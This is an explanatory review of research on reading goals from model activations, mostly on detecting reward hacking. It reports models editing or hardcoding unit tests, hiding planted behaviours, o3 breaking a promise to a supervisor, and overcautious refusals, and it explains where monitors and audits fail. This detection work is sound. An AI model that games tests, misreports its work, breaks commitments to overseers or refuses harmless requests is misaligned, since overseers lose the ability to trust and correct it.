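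Before a model starts to answer, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. Across four models and two sets of questions, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time. Ranking by question length alone was right 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the neurons did. By the end of the answer, the neurons' figure was mostly above 80%.

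In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, deleting the value neurons by setting 1% of the columns to zero at one early layer lowered accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 20%, averaged over four such layers. Deleting random columns had little effect. Accuracy on factual questions also stayed about the same, which Xu and colleagues take as a hint that the neurons are specifically related to reward. However, damage that ruins a page of reasoning could leave a short factual answer intact. Xu and colleagues warn that these columns may overlap with the few that have unusually large activations, and deleting those could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to value.

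In the dopamine neuron experiment, the researchers had a model write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted $\delta$. This raised accuracy to 72%, compared with 66% when they chose at random. The signal is therefore informative, but the researchers, rather than the model, used it to choose between versions.

Both results support the view that the model estimates success, but they don't show that it prefers to succeed. They also reveal little about the training objective, because the researchers trained the probes on answers they had labelled correct or incorrect, and value neurons appeared in general chat models as well as in models trained with rewards for correct maths. These problems also can't show whether the neurons track correctness or reward. The two differ in reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what the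 reward was meant to encourage.

### Incentives in simple games

In a game with known payoffs, researchers can calculate how strongly a player should favour each move. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) uses all 144 games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 4 if the other player cooperates and 2 if not, while cooperating earns 3 or 1. Against an opponent who moves at random, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2, so the incentive to defect is 1.

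Linear probes could identify which move the incentive favoured in all four models tested. Two of these were the base version of Qwen2.5, trained only to predict text, and the version further trained to follow instructions. These two made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and the incentive was about equally easy to read from both. But when the internal signal of the incentive was stronger than the payoffs alone would predict, the instruction-tuned model was more likely to choose the move that game theory recommends, by about 5 percentage points per standard deviation. The base model's choices showed no such link to the signal.

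Ferraz and colleagues then strengthened the signal. In games where one move is better whatever the opponent does, this raised the probability of that move in both Qwen models, and the effect was about four times as large in the instruction-tuned model. A Llama model gave mixed results. The intervention didn't reliably change which move the models made.

Further training changed how a quantity affected the choice but left the quantity itself and the behaviour almost the same. This suggests a way to look for traces of a training objective that an ordinary probe would miss, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models. The experiment supports a preference between two moves given the payoffs in the prompt, but it can't show that the models prefer high payoffs in general.

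### From preferring a result to working for it

A model with a goal should reject options that can't achieve it in time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B. A linear probe could distinguish short-term from long-term choices with 99% accuracy, and steering more than tripled the odds of a long-term choice. The model was then offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away. About half the time, it chose the sum that would arrive too late, mostly because of the position of the options. So a preference about time can be easy to read and steer in a model that doesn't plan sensibly around a deadline. Some larger models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

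Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of new choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose winning entry would bring about a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome picked work done for a preferred outcome over work done for a dispreferred one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the judges picked that version 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

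These utilities describe preferences among outcomes, but they don't seem to act as goals in this setting. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But the models were still only choosing between options, not working to bring an outcome about.

Outcomes do sometimes affect effort. When winning would fund something harmful, Zhou and Ackerman's models did worse work, and the judges preferred it to work with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a multi-step task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence may be a better measure of a goal than the quality of a single text, because the model has to keep working towards the same result over many steps. Researchers could next read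 the preference vector at the start of such a task and test whether it predicts how long the model keeps going.

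## Can activations reveal that a model is chasing a proxy reward?

A coding model rewarded for passing tests can earn the same reward by writing a working program, which is what its developers want, or by editing the tests. Developers who know about the test editing need a way to recognise it, while developers who don't know what the model has learned to exploit must first discover it. Most attempts to detect reward hacking from activations deal with recognition, and a method that works for recognition may not help with discovery.

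### Outliers in a reward model

Developers often train a chat model against a *reward model*, a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model gives each response a score. The difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to the other, by the same formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents' choices.

The reward model can pick up cues that merely tend to accompany good responses, such as length, and the chat model then learns to exploit them. In simulations for *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a larger model in place of human raters. Late in training, the chat model's scores from an ordinary reward model kept rising while its scores from the larger model fell.

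Their remedy was an *information bottleneck*. The reward model has to compress each response into a short description $S$ and compute the reward from that alone. With $X$ for the responses and $Y$ for people's ranking of them, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $I$ measures shared information. The first term rewards the description for predicting the ranking. The second charges for anything else it retains about the response, at a price set by $\beta$.

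In practice, the network gives each dimension of the description a mean $m$ and a spread $s$, and draws a random value from that bell curve. If the reference is a standard bell curve, the charge for one dimension is $\beta$ times

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

A dimension with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every response incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. Giving a response a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the predicted rankings enough to offset that penalty.

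Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked responses ended up far from the others in this compressed space. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), turns this into a measurement. It takes the chat model's responses from before reinforcement learning, finds their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the compressed space, and computes the *Mahalanobis distance* of each new response:

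$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This measures distance relative to how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one dimension and 1 along another. A response that differs from the average by 10 units has a distance of 1 if the difference is along the first dimension and 10 if it is along the second. If ordinary responses follow a bell curve in both dimensions, 1% of them have a distance above 3.03. The warning signal is the share of new responses beyond a threshold like this.

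Miao and colleagues tested the signal on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they trained the models against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off-target, padded or repetitive, and the hacked responses formed a separate group at large distances. The pattern held across 15 datasets. The hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance instead.

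The signal failed in the ordinary reward model's activations, where many of the outliers weren't hacked responses. The researchers' explanation is that an ordinary reward model retains a lot of information unrelated to people's preferences. A response could then be an outlier because of, say, an unusual topic. The bottleneck removes much of that variation.

False alarms are still possible with the bottleneck. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the responses, and a new kind of good answer could lie as far from the old ones as a padded answer does. The 1% threshold may flag more than 1% of ordinary responses, because the researchers discard the most extreme ones before estimating the spread. The signal could also miss hacks if the chat model exploits a cue that the bottleneck removed.

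They also trained chat models with a penalty on the distance. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama 2 model's responses 39% of the time and the unpenalised model's 16% of the time; the rest were ties. The penalty seems to help, but a small distance is no longer independent evidence of good behaviour once a model has been trained to keep it small.

All these activations come from the reward model, which reads the finished response. They can show that a response is unusual in a way that matters to the reward, but not why the chat model wrote it. A chat model that pads its answers out of habit would look the same as one that pads them to get a higher score.

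### A monitor trained on examples

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor to detect reward hacking from the activations of the model that does the hacking. They fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is scored. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations in the last four layers into features, then trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell which version the activations came from. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all the tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

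They then tested the monitor on versions left out of its training, which were trained on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples. The average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, though it levelled off somewhat in Qwen. The table uses the F1 score to compare the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the same answers. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

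| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are less informative than they look, because F1 depends on how common hacks are. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.95. The perfect scores in the top row may only mean that there were no hacks to detect. The 5% row would be the most impressive if hacks were rare there, since flagging every answer would then score poorly. An overseer would also want to know the false-alarm rate on honest answers, which F1 alone doesn't provide.

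The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the style of School of Reward Hacks, as well as the hacking itself. Their training data labelled every token from the hacking version as hacking, including tokens in honest sentences. One could test for this by fine-tuning another version on honest answers to the same prompts and checking whether the monitor flags that version as hacking.

When the models reasoned step by step, the hacking probability started high and faded in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. Reasoning also raised the probability in the Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5 or 10% hacking examples, but left it low in the versions trained on none. Wilhelm and colleagues see this as a chance to catch hacking before the model finishes its answer, but the scores in the table come from averages over whole answers, so they don't show how accurate an early warning would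 be.

Some evidence comes from models that nobody had fine-tuned to hack. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings Anthropic published about its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish training environments that were easier to hack from those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

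The steering result suggests that the model uses the representation to earn reward, not just that the representation can be read from its activations. This doesn't prove that the model is hacking, because knowing how the work will be checked also helps an honest programmer do better.

### Traces that training leaves behind

Wilhelm and colleagues had to train their monitor on known examples of hacking. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tried to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing any of the fine-tuning data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

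To interpret an average difference, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model produced. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although neither the web text nor the number sequences were about cats. They also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote, which produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended tripling the risk in reply to an unrelated request.

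They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat did so for 39% with fifty questions. The standard for "broad" was loose, since for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it was enough to say that the training was about baking cakes. On a five-point scale, the agent with the activation differences scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

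The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favoring cakes. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, but lowered it on ordinary text in two of them, so the constant bias was making those two models worse at predicting ordinary text.

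Mixing ordinary data into the training data mostly removes the trace. The researchers added varying amounts of web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably in three small models and reduced it to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well, so in some cases there was less to find. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

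This makes proxy goals harder to find, because a model that learns to please its grader while training on thousands of different tasks has no single subject for its activations to lean towards. It is also easier to tell from the trace what the data was about than what the model learned to do with it. Among six models trained on bad advice, the activation differences alone were enough to detect harmful data or odd behaviour in only three.

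Given this result, a constant trace of School of Reward Hacks could also explain part of the score of the monitor that Wilhelm and colleagues trained. The 5% mixtures are less open to this objection because dilution weakens such traces. But a classifier trained to find one particular trace may detect it at much greater dilution than an agent looking for anything unusual could.

### Reconstructing the reward from outputs

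Another way to recognise hacking is to work out which reward would explain how training changed a model's responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *IR³* without reading the model's activations. They assume that training has found the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model. If the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_0(y|x)$ and the trained one with probability $\pi(y|x)$, the reward is then

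$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the original model and $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. A response that became four times as likely must therefore have earned $1.39\beta$ more than one whose probability stayed the same.

To estimate the reward from samples, Beigi and colleagues show a new network one response from the trained model and four from the original, train it to pick out the trained model's response, and use its scores as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed and true rewards ranked responses similarly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. This agreement doesn't make the reconstruction unique, as the earlier discussion of inverse reinforcement learning suggests, and the researchers claim only that it explains the change in behaviour.

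They then split the reconstructed reward into features and looked for ones that contributed unusually much to the reward of responses already labelled as hacked. The combined contribution of these features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the original reward. Measuring length alone did so 79% of the time when the hack was writing too much, but simple rules did worse on other hacks.

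The researchers also retrained the model with a penalty on the suspicious features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. This is good evidence that the features contributed to the overcaution. But finding the features requires about 100 to 500 hacked examples, so someone has to know what the hacking looks like first.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

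Højmark and colleagues can test a model they suspect is optimizing for its grader's approval without knowing which tricks it uses. Their test changes what the model has learned about the grader's preferences. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and style guides, and fine-tune two copies of the model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the model is optimizing for its grader's approval, the two copies should write different code.

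Changing a model's beliefs about only one party didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured the compact style, reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. Putting the two parties in conflict blocks this kind of inference.

If the copy whose grader favours a behaviour shows it at rate $p_1$, and the copy whose grader opposes it shows it at rate $p_2$, the measure is

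$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The researchers first tried the test on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but in three of the four sets of tasks it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that training hadn't fully overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. If so, the test was right about that version, but its result would look the same as a false alarm.

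Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. Both models had learned to edit the unit tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the trained Kimi K2.5 it was 15, compared with 2 in the original. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so the result suggests that learning one hack made the models more responsive to their grader in general.

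The most realistic evidence comes from early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and was then given a task that required it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. On the scale above, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, as if it had already learned that this was what counted.

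This is evidence for a proxy goal that arose during training, though it comes from a single run. A model that shows no gap may still be unsafe, because it may have failed to learn what the documents said or to recall it during the task. The test also compares only the parties that researchers think to include. It would combine well with activation methods, because if a direction represents what the grader wants, removing it from both copies should close the gap between them.

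### Looking for a goal nobody has named

To study discovery, researchers play *auditing games*, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, and three of four teams found the objective. People who know the answer can't play the same game again, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigates 56 purpose-built versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has been trained not to admit it.

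With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58% without using activations. It had a second model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

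False leads were part of the reason. One tool steered models towards honesty, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent followed up these false confessions and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The agent made ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right, so even the success rates don't reflect its many wrong accusations.

The agent can also fail to use a clue in the activations. One planted behaviour was a form of reward hacking, in which the model responded to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results and presenting this as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and failed to work out what the model was doing. In another case, features about regulation and criticism of government helped the agent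 find a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With the plain-text tool, it found the bias in 15.

Minder and colleagues had good results with a tool that compares a model with its earlier version, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test one. It might have helped, though partly because the behaviours were planted through narrow fine-tuning. These audits show that investigators can discover a planted goal without being told what it is. In the o3 experiments, the goal arose on its own, but the researchers suspected it from the start. Finding a proxy goal that nobody planted or suspected would be a much harder test, and none of these activation methods has passed it.
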